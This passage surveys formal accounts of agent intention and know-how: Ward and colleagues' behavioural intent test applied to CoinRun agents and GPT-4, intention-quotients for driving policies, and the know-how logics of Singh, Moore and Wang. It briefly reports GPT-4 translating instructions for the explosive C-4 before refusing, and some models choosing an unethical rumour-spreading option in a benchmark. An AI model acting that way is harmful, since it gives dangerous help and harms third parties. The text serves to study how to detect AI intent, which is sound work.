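- **Choice.** The agent must have had alternatives, and must have acted on its plan instead of merely making it. If the result depends on later actions, the agent must be committed to those.
- **Knowledge.** The agent must be able to be aware of the result. Its action must cause the result, and the agent must foresee this. The analyst judges cause and foresight from the agent's point of view.
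- **Timing and success.** What matters is the agent's intention when it acted. The result need not be likely, and it need not occur.
- **Scope.** Necessary means are directly intended, and nearly certain side effects are obliquely intended.

Ward and colleagues list seven of these criteria and claim that their definition meets all but the one about side effects, because it covers only direct intent. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton uses the aircraft example to propose an addition to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition that would cover such side effects.

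The test in the Law Commission's 1993 wording is whether the person knew that the side effect would occur, in the ordinary course of events, if the main purpose succeeded. This is close to Singh's definition, under which an agent intends whatever occurs in every scenario where its strategy succeeds, but the legal test also requires that the agent knew. Singh's definition is therefore a reasonable first approximation to what an agent should answer for, despite its apparent defect as an account of intention. A designer may need both a causal test for the agent's aims and a broader test for the harm the agent knowingly accepts.

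Ashton's own definition of direct intent blurs this distinction. It requires a free choice, the ability to observe or infer the result, foreseeable causation and an aim. But an agent meets the aim requirement if it had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Bob could have left the garage alone, which would have been safer for Alice's car, so the loss of the car counts as directly intended if the definition is read literally. Ashton defends the rule as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts.

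### What happens when researchers apply the test to AI systems?

An observer usually can't inspect the beliefs and preferences of a trained AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes policy only when it gains from the change. No real system is known to meet these conditions, so the results below are only evidence about intention.

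Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards a system for good results. In the video game CoinRun, the player must reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and another on levels where its position varied. When they put the coin directly in front of the first agent, it carried on to the end of the level. The second agent collected coins wherever they were and no longer headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not. They ran no new experiments and did not test every combination of outcomes, which the full definition requires. For the first agent, the evidence shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

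They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. These are single conversations, so they do not show how often the model behaves this way.

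One of the conversations shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user was guaranteed to have this knowledge, the test implies that it had intended to teach them to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings, and in both the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognize his uncle. Or the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

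In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a multiple-choice test and applied it to models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Each question describes a situation and offers several responses. A second version adds that the outcome of one response has already happened, for example that a user with a headache has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point for helpful intent if it chooses a helpful response in the first version and a different helpful one in the second.

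GPT-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored close to perfect for helpful and harmless intent. The smallest models in each family scored lowest, and models fine-tuned for conversation generally did better than those without it. Worked examples helped large models and hurt small ones. The researchers link the low scores to weak reasoning, so the test partly measures whether a model detects that its first answer no longer makes sense.

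A separate set of questions tested whether models intend unethical means to an end. In one, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable post belongs to their boss. The model can suggest discussing career goals or spreading rumours about the boss. The second version removes the obstacle. A model intends the unethical means if it suggests rumours only when they are needed. No model did this consistently. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent because it typically chose the unethical response in both versions, so a low score is not evidence of good conduct.

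GPT-4 generated the questions, which may have favoured GPT-4, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Two more recent papers examine one of the definition's assumptions, that something like beliefs or reasoning inside a language model drives its choices, without applying the definition itself. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers amplified a Llama or Gemma model's internal representation of the belief it had not acted on. This shifted the model's decision in the expected direction significantly more often than chance.

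*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a model's second-choice action into its written reasoning. In the 201 cases examined, this action differed from the one the model eventually took. The model's preference always switched to the inserted action when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. The reasoning text clearly affects the choice, but a preference that a few inserted words can reverse is weak evidence of what the model was aiming at, at least before it has settled on an action.

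### Scoring an agent against the best and worst policies

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) aims to distinguish intentional harm from accidents after the fact, without knowing the agent's preferences. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A *policy*, π, determines the agent's action in each state.

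For any state s, let P_π(s) be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event in question, such as a collision. Let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could produce. The *scope of agency*, σ, measures how much the agent could influence the event:

σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

The *intention-quotient*, ρ, measures how close the agent came to making the event as likely as possible:

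ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

An agent that does all it can to cause the event scores 1, and one that does all it can to avoid it scores 0. The researchers judge a whole sequence of states by averaging the scores, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the average scope was at least 0.5. In the original sequence, the first car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope was only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion. They then generated similar sequences by varying the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution, and compared three driving policies.

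| Driving policy | Sequences examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

This method is useful for telling whether an agent could have avoided an event and whether it acted accordingly, but it can't by itself tell an aim from a side effect. If Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car and the car is otherwise safe, he scores 1 for both quotient and scope, as he would if he had set out to destroy it. Similarly, the first car might have been driving fast to save time, which also makes a collision more likely. Varying the scenario can help, for instance by parking Alice's car in another street, but only if the analyst thinks of the right variation.

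Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because their method does not reveal what the agent believes. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment and a way of translating the agent, which may be a neural network, into a policy within that model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the two measures from reaching certain states to satisfying any condition that a logical formula can express, but does not add the agent's preferences.

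### How much depends on the analyst's choices?

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which variables the causal model uses. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. If diverted, it will hit and kill a man on the loop, and his body will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider two models of this case. In the first, the trolley hitting the man and the man's death are separate variables, and the hit stops the trolley, so the person who diverts it intends to hit the man but not to kill him. In the second, a single variable covers both, so the same person intends his death. They suggest that the second model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

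The analyst must also decide which alternatives to compare with the agent's action. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 unit to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. If the four clinics were guaranteed, he would not switch. So he intends to support only schools if his choice is compared with all the alternatives, but both schools and clinics if it is compared only with doing nothing. They prefer the second answer and give reasons for restricting the comparison, but accept that people may disagree about the right model.

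Singh's definition also depends on the designer's vocabulary, but this dependence is a more serious problem for causal accounts, because the causal test is supposed to settle whether a death was a means or a side effect. A principled solution would be to use the distinctions that the agent makes. For a language model, researchers would first have to find out what those distinctions are.

Preferences are at least as hard to establish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities, and may not decide by maximizing expected utility. Behaviour alone often fits several combinations of belief and preference. A robot that chooses medium heat may not care how quickly the room warms, or it may care but believe that the window will stay shut. If an observer tells it that the window is about to open and it switches to high heat, it probably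 cared about speed and had wrongly expected the window to stay shut. If it stays on medium, it may not care about speed, or it may not have understood the warning.

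## What does it take to know how to achieve an outcome?

The cash machine with jammed rollers intends to pay but lacks the physical means. Someone who has forgotten the combination of her safe can turn the dial to any number but doesn't know which numbers to choose. A theory of know-how has to cover both kinds of failure. The main accounts differ on what an agent must know, and on whether it still knows how to do something that its present circumstances prevent.

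An older dispute about how know-how relates to factual knowledge underlies this question. *Intellectualists* hold that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, so that someone who knows how to open a safe knows an answer to the question "How can I open it?" *Anti-intellectualists* follow Ryle and tend to equate know-how with an ability. The first formal theories were closer to intellectualism.

### Moore's executable plans

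McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that some strategy would achieve its goal. Such a language needs formal versions of causality, ability and knowledge. Robert Moore worked out how knowledge bears on action in his 1979 MIT thesis, revised as *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980). Most planning research assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its situation. In *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) pointed out that an agent without such knowledge has to check both that a plan's physical prerequisites are met and that it has the information to carry the plan out.

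Singh summarizes Moore's account in *Know-How*, the fourth chapter of *Multiagent Systems*. An agent knows how to achieve p by following a plan P if two conditions hold:

- it knows that P achieves p;
- it can execute P, which means that it can identify every action in P.

To identify an action, the agent must know its *rigid designator*, a name that picks out the same action in all possible circumstances. "Dial 347" is a rigid designator, but "dial the combination of the safe" is not, because it describes a different action for each possible combination. Someone who has forgotten the combination knows that the plan "dial the combination" would open the safe but can't execute it. If a plan contains a condition, the agent must also know whether the condition is true. In 1987, Leora Morgenstern extended the theory to plans that include asking other people for information, such as phoning the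 safe's owner.

Singh thought Moore's analysis was useful for describing what a planner needs to know, but he objected to treating it as a theory of know-how in general. In Moore's analysis, there must be a particular plan that the agent knows will work. Ryle had denied that people plan every component of an intelligent action, and even agents that plan decide many of their actions as they go, as the robot in the busy hall must.

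Singh also thought that researchers had underrated know-how as an explanation of behaviour. A man who walks through the rain with his umbrella closed may not know how to open it, but an observer who considers only beliefs and intentions must conclude that he hasn't noticed the rain or wants to get wet.

### What can the agent force?

Singh replaces the plan with a *tree of actions*. A tree consists of a first action and a set of smaller trees, one of which the agent chooses when the first action ends. In his example, a sailor heads straight for the equator and then sets the sails according to the wind. Even without predicting the wind before she leaves, she is able to reach her destination if, whatever the wind turns out to be, some setting of the sails will get her there.

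Like a strategy, the tree may be only the designer's record of how the agent selects its actions. A tree's finite depth limits the number of actions the agent may need. The smaller trees must each begin with a different action, because if two began with the same one, the agent would have to choose between them before seeing where that action led.

*Know-How* first defines ability without reference to what the agent knows. E⟨a⟩true means that action a is available, i.e. the agent performs it on at least one scenario. A[a]q means that q holds at the end of a on every scenario where the agent performs a. (Singh's 1994 version also accepts an outcome that occurs partway through an action.) The symbol ∧ means "and", ∅ is the empty tree, and τ1 to τm are the smaller trees.

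| Tree | The agent can force p with this tree if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | p | The outcome already holds, so the agent need do nothing |
| a | E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a]p | The agent can perform a, and p results whatever else happens |
| ⟨a; τ1, …, τm⟩ | E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a](τ1 forces p, or …, or τm forces p) | The agent can perform a, and wherever a leads, at least one of the smaller trees forces p from there |

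An agent is *able* to achieve p if at least one tree forces p. The third clause refers back to the whole definition, so a designer can apply the definition by working backwards from the outcome.

Singh illustrates this with an abstract diagram in which the outcome takes either one step or two. An automatic door fits the diagram. A robot wants the door open (p), and it can press a button (a) or wait (b). If nobody is standing close to the other side, the first press opens the door. If somebody is, the press only makes that person step back, and the next press is certain to open the door. Pressing the button when the door is already open shuts it again. Working backwards gives the following results:

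1. If the first press has opened the door, p holds, and the empty tree is enough.
2. If the first press has only moved the person back, p does not hold, but a second press forces it. The tree is the single action a.
3. At the start, the robot can press the button, and each of the two places to which this may lead has a tree that forces p. The robot therefore forces p with the tree ⟨a; a, ∅⟩.

Under this tree, the robot presses once, then presses again if the door is still shut and stops if it is open. No fixed number of presses would always work, because one press fails to open the door if somebody is standing close, and a second press shuts it again if nobody is.

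### Adding knowledge at each step

A robot with no camera can press the button as well as any other, so it has the ability. But after the first press it can't tell whether the door is open, so it doesn't know whether to press again. Singh defines know-how by putting K, "the agent knows that", in front of every clause in the definition of ability.

| Tree | The agent knows how to achieve p with this tree if |
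|---|---|
| ∅ | K p |
| a | K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a] K p) |
| ⟨a; τ1, …, τm⟩ | K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a](the agent knows how to achieve p with τ1, or …, or with τm)) |

The agent must know that the first action is available and that, wherever it leads, it will then know how to continue. Singh, in *Know-How*, a survey chapter of 1999 that shares its title with the chapter of 1994, reduces the definition to one line. Writing Kh p for "the agent knows how to achieve p":

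Kh p if and only if K p, or there is an action a such that K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a] Kh p)

The tree ⟨a; a, ∅⟩ still works for a robot that can see the door, because the robot knows after each press whether p holds, but no tree works for the robot without a camera.

Singh requires that the agent finally know that p holds, even though the goal is p and not knowledge of p, because an agent that has achieved p without knowing it may go on acting and undo it. The robot without a camera may have opened the door with its first press and then shut it with its second. If no later action could undo the outcome, ignorance would do less harm, but the agent would still waste effort and would not know when to turn to something else.

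Singh derives several consequences from the definition:

- An agent that knows how to achieve something knows that it knows how.
- If it knows how to reach a position from which it will know how to achieve p, it already knows how to achieve p.
- If it knows how to achieve p, and knows that from now on it will always know that p brings q with it, then it also knows how to achieve q.

Under the last of these, Bratman's bomber knows how to destroy the school as well as the munitions plant. A similar closure property was a defect in Singh's account of intention, but it is not a defect in an account of know-how, because the bomber can knowingly destroy the school whether or not that is the aim.

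Singh's definition is still demanding. The robot in the hall needs no list of steps, but it must know at the outset that, whoever gets in its way, it will always know what to do next. A robot that always finds a way past, but isn't in a position to know that it will, has the ability but not the know-how. Singh softens this requirement by treating the knowledge as implicit, so the agent need not be able to state it or derive anything from it. With that qualification, Singh's view is closer to Moore's than his criticism suggests. Both require factual knowledge, but Singh's agent can leave its later choices open.

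Singh also defines know-how for strategies such as "if the tray is empty, then do(the agent holds a ream)". The agent must know how to carry out each step. It must also know which step comes next, but not until it has to begin that step. To follow this strategy, it must know whether the tray is empty. Singh proves that an agent knows how to achieve an outcome by some strategy exactly when it knows how to achieve it by some tree of actions, so a designer can use whichever description is more convenient.

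A designer can include know-how in a specification, for example by requiring that a robot assistant know how to climb the stairs when someone calls it from above. For a particular robot, this might require charged batteries, a light load and legs that extend far enough. The designer might therefore make the robot recharge every hour and carry only small packages upstairs. The robot can then also use this know-how for other purposes, such as taking up an unexpected delivery.

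Keeping a condition true needs a separate definition, which the 1999 chapter supplies. An agent knows how to maintain p (written Km p) if p holds now, the agent knows this, and some action is sure to leave it still knowing how to maintain p:

Km p if and only if K p, and there is an action a such that K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a] Km p)

The only change in form from Kh is that "and" replaces "or". The effect is large because an agent can achieve an outcome in a limited number of steps and then stop, but maintaining one has no last step. A thermostat would need this kind of know-how to keep a room at 20 degrees.

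### How many tries does it take to open a safe?

Singh's main example of ability without know-how involves a safe. An agent that can dial every combination is able to open the safe, because one of them is correct. To know how to open it, the agent must also know which combination to dial.

Suppose the safe has 1,000 possible combinations, from 000 to 999, and the agent has no idea which is right. The model then contains 1,000 moments that the agent cannot tell apart, one for each possible combination. At every one of them, some action opens the safe, so the agent is able to open it and knows that it is able to. But any particular action, such as dialling 347, opens the safe at only one of these moments. If a single wrong attempt locks the safe for good, there is no action that the agent knows will work, so it doesn't know how to open the safe.

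The 1994 chapter does not limit the number of attempts, and without a limit the example fails. If wrong attempts are harmless, the agent can dial 000, stop if the safe opens, dial 001 if it doesn't, and so on, which forms a tree with a depth of 1,000. This tree satisfies every clause of the definition as long as the agent can see whether the safe has opened and keeps track of the combinations it has tried. After 999 failures, the agent knows that the one remaining combination will work. In the 1999 chapter, Singh adds the assumption that one wrong combination rules out any later success.

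More generally, suppose the agent has k attempts left and m combinations that it cannot rule out. Each failure reduces both numbers by one. If k is at least m, the agent can open the safe by trying each combination in turn. If k is smaller, any sequence of attempts misses at least one combination that might be right. So the agent knows how to open the safe exactly when k ≥ m.

| Attempts allowed | Has the ability? | Knows how? | Chance of success if all combinations are equally likely |
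|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.1% |
| 10 | Yes | No | 1% |
| 999 | Yes | No | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The agent can gain know-how by learning a fact. If someone tells it that the combination ends in 7, only 100 combinations are left, and 100 attempts are enough.

The table shows two limitations that should worry a designer. A 99.9% chance of success counts the same as a 0.1% chance, which only a theory with probabilities can fix. The definition also ignores time. If each attempt takes ten seconds, an agent can try 1,000 combinations in just under three hours, and most people would accept that it knows how to open the safe. With a ten-digit code, the same method could take more than 3,000 years, but the agent still counts as knowing how because the tree is finite. Singh identifies bounded time as a problem for further work.

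### Knowing that some strategy works

The safe has a smaller relative in a card game that Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, used to teach the same distinction. An Ace and a Joker lie face down, and the player wins by choosing the Ace. She has a winning strategy, which is to pick whichever card is the Ace, and she knows that she has one. But there is no card of which she knows that picking it wins. In the notation used so far:

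- K(there is an action a such that A[a] win) is true;
- there is an action a such that K(A[a] win) is false.

The two statements differ only in whether K comes before or after "there is an action". Philosophers call the knowledge in the first statement *de dicto* and that in the second *de re*. Singh's definition requires *de re* knowledge at each step. In a 2007 paper about what agents can achieve with imperfect information, Wojciech Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes called such knowledge *constructive knowledge*.

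Another way to secure it is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action at all moments that the agent cannot tell apart. "Pick the Ace" is not uniform, because it means picking the left-hand card in one case and the right-hand card in the other. Pacuit takes another example from Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard's 2006 work on uniform choices. Ann, who is blind, has her hand on a light switch and can toggle it or leave it alone. If the light is off, toggling the switch turns it on, and if the light is already on, leaving the switch alone keeps it on. Ann knows that one of her options will result in the light being on, but neither option works in both cases, so she cannot knowingly turn the light on.

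Even knowing that a particular strategy wins may not be enough. In another of Pacuit's games, Ann moves after a first move of x or y, but she can't tell which it was. She wins by answering x with a, or y with b. Ann knows *de re* that the strategy "a after x, b after y" wins, since she can write it down, but she can't use it because she won't know which reply to make. Moore's second condition covers this case, as does Singh's requirement that an agent know the result of each test in its strategy.

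Herzig and Troquard worked in *stit* logic (short for "seeing to it that"), in which an agent sees to it that something is true if its present choice guarantees it. In Hein Duijf's simple version of know-how in this logic, an agent knows how to achieve φ if it knows that it has a choice by which it would knowingly see to it that φ. If the agent always knows which actions are available to it, having such a choice is enough. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) treats that assumption as a limitation of Herzig and Troquard's models. For example, a driver with an old battery may not know whether starting the car is an action available to her this morning. If the battery is good, she has a choice by which she would knowingly start the car, but she does not know beforehand that she has it.

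The 2019 paper therefore separates what an agent knows before it chooses (*ex ante*) from what it knows once it has chosen (*ex interim*). The agent knows how to bring about φ if it knows *ex ante* that it could knowingly bring about φ. Singh's clauses lead to the same conclusion about the driver, because they put the availability of the action, E⟨a⟩true, inside the scope of K.

### Does a pianist with a broken arm know how to play?

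Singh's definition of know-how applies to a particular moment and to the actions available then. It therefore implies that a concert pianist who breaks her arm no longer knows how to play the piano, and that a chef who has run out of sugar no longer knows how to make a cake. Many people would say that both still know how.

Singh deliberately treats ability and opportunity together. The traditional approach separates *ability*, which the pianist with the broken arm keeps, from *opportunity*, which she has temporarily lost. Saying that she has the ability then means that she would succeed if she had the opportunity. To test this claim, a designer has to compare the actual situation with one in which she has the opportunity, and it can be hard to make sure that the change neither creates nor destroys the ability. If her arm needs six months in plaster, she may have lost her touch by the time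 she gets the opportunity back. Singh avoids this comparison, but accepts that his definition of ability fits ordinary language less well. In his model, a robot can move forward in a hall but not when it is up against a wall.

Whether the pianist knows how to play the sonata also depends on how the designer words the outcome. Waiting counts as an action in Singh's model, and "eventually" has no deadline. If she knows that her arm will heal and that she will keep her skill, then waiting and then playing is a tree that works, so she knows how to play the sonata eventually, but not how to play it tonight.

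Singh's 1999 chapter also defines *reliable know-how*, which an agent has if it knows how to achieve the outcome at every moment in the model. This is closer to the idea of a lasting skill, but the pianist would lack it if there were even one possible moment at which she couldn't play, so almost no human skill would qualify. Singh suggests that a version restricted to relevant moments would be closer to ordinary language, though more complex.

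Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, instead writes the circumstances into the claim. He observes that people who say they know how to do something usually take certain conditions for granted. Someone who knows how to get from Taipei's airport to the city centre assumes that the trains are running or that the taxi drivers are not on strike. His formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given the precondition ψ. It is true if there is a sequence of actions that meets two requirements from every state in which ψ holds:

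- the agent can always complete the sequence, however its actions turn out (Wang calls such a sequence *strongly executable*);
- the sequence always ends in a state in which φ holds.

The pianist knows how to play given that her arm is uninjured, and the chef knows how to make a cake given the ingredients. These claims stay true even when her arm is broken and the chef has no ingredients, because the formula covers all the states in the model, not just the present one.

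The second requirement excludes luck. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket does not know how to win, because the same purchase loses in other states. The order of the conditions also matters. Suppose a doctor sees a symptom with two possible causes, one cured by treatment a followed by b, and the other by b followed by a. No sequence works for both causes, so the doctor knows how to cure the patient given the cause, but not given only the symptom. This is again the difference between knowing that some strategy works and knowing which one does.

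Someone can know how to achieve an outcome without knowing their starting point. Wang describes a person who is on a certain part of a floor but doesn't know exactly where. Moving right and then up leads to safety from every place she might be, so she knows how to reach safety even if she never learns where she started. Moving up first, or moving right twice, may fail.

Wang's definition is too strict about the automatic door, because a fixed sequence cannot include a conditional step such as "press again if the door is still shut". It is also too generous when the precondition is impossible. If the model contains no state in which the pianist's arm is sound, every sequence trivially satisfies both requirements, so by this definition she knows how to do anything given a sound arm. The claim is informative only if the designer includes states in which the precondition holds.

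### Plans that an agent cannot tell apart

In Wang's logic, an agent knows how to achieve a goal if a suitable plan exists among the actions it can perform. Wang recognized this as a new kind of omniscience. Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2023) weaken this omniscience in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*. In their example, a baker can perform nine mixing methods, including beating, creaming and folding, but does not realize that they sometimes produce different results. She gets a good cake when she happens to use the right method. Under Wang's definition, she knows how to bake the cake because a plan with the right method exists.

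Areces and colleagues give each agent a set of plans it can access, divided into groups of plans the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ if there is a group in which every plan is strongly executable from every ψ-state and always ends in a φ-state. The baker's group contains the plan with the right method and others with wrong ones, so she doesn't know how to bake the cake. The definition also covers a baker who thinks the order of adding milk and flour makes no difference, and one who doesn't distinguish opening the oven once from opening it repeatedly. Plans the agent cannot access, perhaps because they are too complex for it to have considered, do not count.

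The change removes a principle that Wang had wanted. In his logic, an agent that knows how to get from p to r and from r to q also knows how to get from p to q, because it can join the two sequences. Under the 2023 definition, such an agent may not know how to get from p to q. For example, a baker may know how to turn flour into dough and dough into a loaf without having worked out that she can do one after the other. The 2023 definition gives the same results as Wang's if an agent has access to every plan and can tell all of them apart.

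Other logicians have changed what counts as a plan. One variant of Wang's logic requires every state along the way to satisfy a further condition, such as the alarm staying silent. Another accepts a plan that stops early if it has reached the goal by then, and a third lets the agent skip steps. A 2017 version by Raul Fervari, Andreas Herzig, Yanjun Li and Wang allows plans that branch, as Singh's trees do. The newest extension, Liu and Wang's *Distributed Knowing How* (2025), applies to know-how the idea of *distributed knowledge*, which is the knowledge a group would have if its members pooled their information. For example, two people who each know half the combination of a safe could open it by pooling what they know.

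Recent papers have also settled how hard it is for a computer to reason with these definitions. A designer may want to know whether a set of requirements is consistent, which logicians call *satisfiability*, or whether a given design meets them, which they call *model checking*. The answers so far are:

- For Wang's original logic, satisfiability is NP-complete, as the title of *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) announces. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Model checking is harder still (PSPACE-complete).
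- For the uncertainty-based logic, satisfiability is also NP-complete, but model checking takes only polynomial time, which computer scientists regard as efficient. One likely reason is that the model already lists the groups of plans, so the computer doesn't have to search for a plan.
- For distributed know-how, *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δᵖ₂-Complete* (2026) shows that model checking would be efficient for a computer that could call on an instant solver for NP problems. Satisfiability is an open question.

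### Which definition should a designer use?

Four of the cases above are enough to distinguish the main definitions. In the table, the safe allows one attempt, the robot can see the door, and the baker can't tell the mixing methods apart.

| Definition | Safe | Automatic door | Baker | Pianist with a broken arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's executable plan | No | Yes | No | Has the information, but a physical prerequisite is missing |
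| Singh's ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tonight |
| Singh's know-how | No | Yes | No | Not tonight |
| Wang's knowing how | No | No | Yes | Yes, given a sound arm |
| Areces and colleagues' knowing how | No | No | No | Yes, given a sound arm |

The disagreement about the pianist is largely about the purpose of the question. A concert hall manager who needs a soloist tonight should ask Singh's question, and a music school hiring a teacher for next year should ask Wang's. Pacuit's lecture lists several grades of know-how from a 2008 survey by the philosopher Jeremy Fantl, and two of them fit this case well. The pianist knows a way to play the sonata, but while her arm is in plaster, it is not a way for *her* to play it.

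The disagreement about the baker is more serious, because a designer who relied on Wang's definition would expect a good cake and often not get one. For an agent that must act alone, the designer needs a definition under which the agent can identify the right action, such as Singh's or that of Areces and colleagues. Wang's preconditions are still useful for writing the specification, since they show what the designer is assuming. Wang also proposes a link between the two approaches, in which an agent knows how to achieve φ here and now if, for some condition ψ, it knows that ψ holds and knows how to achieve φ given ψ. The pianist with her arm in plaster fails this test because the condition under which she knows how to play does not hold, so she cannot know that it does.

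## What separates guaranteed achievement from lucky achievement?

An agent that knows how to achieve an outcome can still achieve it by luck. In the cold room described earlier, the robot knows that high heat would force the room to warm quickly. Suppose it chooses medium heat anyway, and the room warms quickly only because the other agent happens to leave the window shut. This success is lucky because the robot did not use its know-how. To tell the two kinds of success apart, a designer has to look at the action the agent chose and at what else might have followed from it.

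### Four ways an outcome can follow an attempt

When an agent tries to bring something about and it happens, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The agent forced it. With high heat, the room warms quickly whatever the other agent does.
- Chance or another agent supplied it. With medium heat, the room warms quickly only if the window stays shut.
- The agent guessed the right action. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe Lizzie, who faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She has one press and no idea which button to choose. She presses the seventh, and it wins.
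- It would have happened anyway. In an example of Singh's, the outcome is the return of Halley's comet. An agent that sets out to achieve this and then waits will get what it wanted.

An achievement is guaranteed if the outcome occurs in every scenario compatible with the agent's choice, and lucky if the outcome occurs but the choice did not guarantee it. This settles the two heating cases, but Lizzie and the comet are harder. If the seventh button is wired to the prize, pressing it guarantees the prize, just as high heat guarantees a warm room. The comet returns in every scenario compatible with waiting. Both outcomes therefore count as guaranteed, yet few people would credit Lizzie with skill or the comet-watcher with anything.

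The line between chance and a right guess also depends on when the facts become fixed. A scratch card's result is fixed before anyone buys it, so buying a winning card forces the win, and the buyer has guessed correctly. Buying a lottery ticket for tonight's draw doesn't force a win, because the draw hasn't happened yet. The two buyers may have the same odds and know equally little, but their cases differ in a model of branching futures.

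### Counting only what the agent forces

Singh's theory counts lucky success when it defines intention but excludes it when it defines ability. The two definitions interpret the strategy do(w) differently, where w is the outcome that the room warms quickly. For intention, an agent carries out do(w) over any stretch of time that ends when w first holds. Three of the four scenarios contain such a stretch: the two with high heat, and the one with medium heat and a shut window. For ability, the 1994 chapter *Know-How* counts only stretches in which the agent follows a tree of actions that forces w. This excludes the medium-heat scenario, where the agent succeeds by luck, and leaves the two with high heat.

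*Combining Intentions and Know-How*, the fifth chapter of Singh's book, concludes from this difference that an agent can know how to achieve something by following its strategy without intending it, because it might also carry out the strategy by accident. In the cold room, the only way to force w is to put the heater on high, so the robot knows how to get the heater on high by following do(w). But do(w) also succeeds in the lucky scenario, where the heater stays on medium, so the robot does not intend the heater to be on high. This seems right, since a robot that only wants the room to warm quickly does not care which setting the heater is on.

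The logician Krister Segerberg published a similar logic in 1989. Its operator δ turns a condition p into δp, the action of bringing p about. According to *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, δp covers every course of events that can result from any program that ends only in states where p holds. Singh objects that this includes cases where p comes about by luck, which makes it closer to his own account of intention than to his account of ability. Yet in his 1999 survey chapter, also called *Know-How*, he describes Segerberg as requiring choices that are sure to succeed.

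These descriptions could be compatible if they differ on whether a program may end with a test. Logics of programs commonly allow this, and a program whose test fails does not run to completion. The program "turn on medium heat, then check that w holds" can end only in a state where w holds, so the lucky scenario would count as bringing w about. Without the test, medium heat can leave the room cold, so only high heat would count. Segerberg's logic has no basic actions such as turning a dial, so it is hard to tell which reading fits. It also leaves out the agent's knowledge, so it cannot distinguish Lizzie's guess from an informed choice.

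### Proper ability and the return of Halley's comet

Singh proves that an agent is able to achieve anything that is bound to happen, such as a comet's return. Just before the comet returns, every action the agent could take leads to the return, so any of them forces it. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, and so on back to the present. If the agent knows the comet is coming and will notice when it arrives, the agent even knows how to achieve the return, by waiting.

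To exclude such cases, *Know-How* introduces *proper ability*. An agent is properly able to achieve p if it is able to achieve p and there is at least one scenario on which p never occurs. With A for "on all scenarios", F for "eventually" and ¬ for "not", the definition is:

properly able to achieve p if and only if (able to achieve p) ∧ ¬A F p

No agent is properly able to make the comet return. An agent also isn't properly able to achieve something that is already true, because "eventually" includes the present moment.

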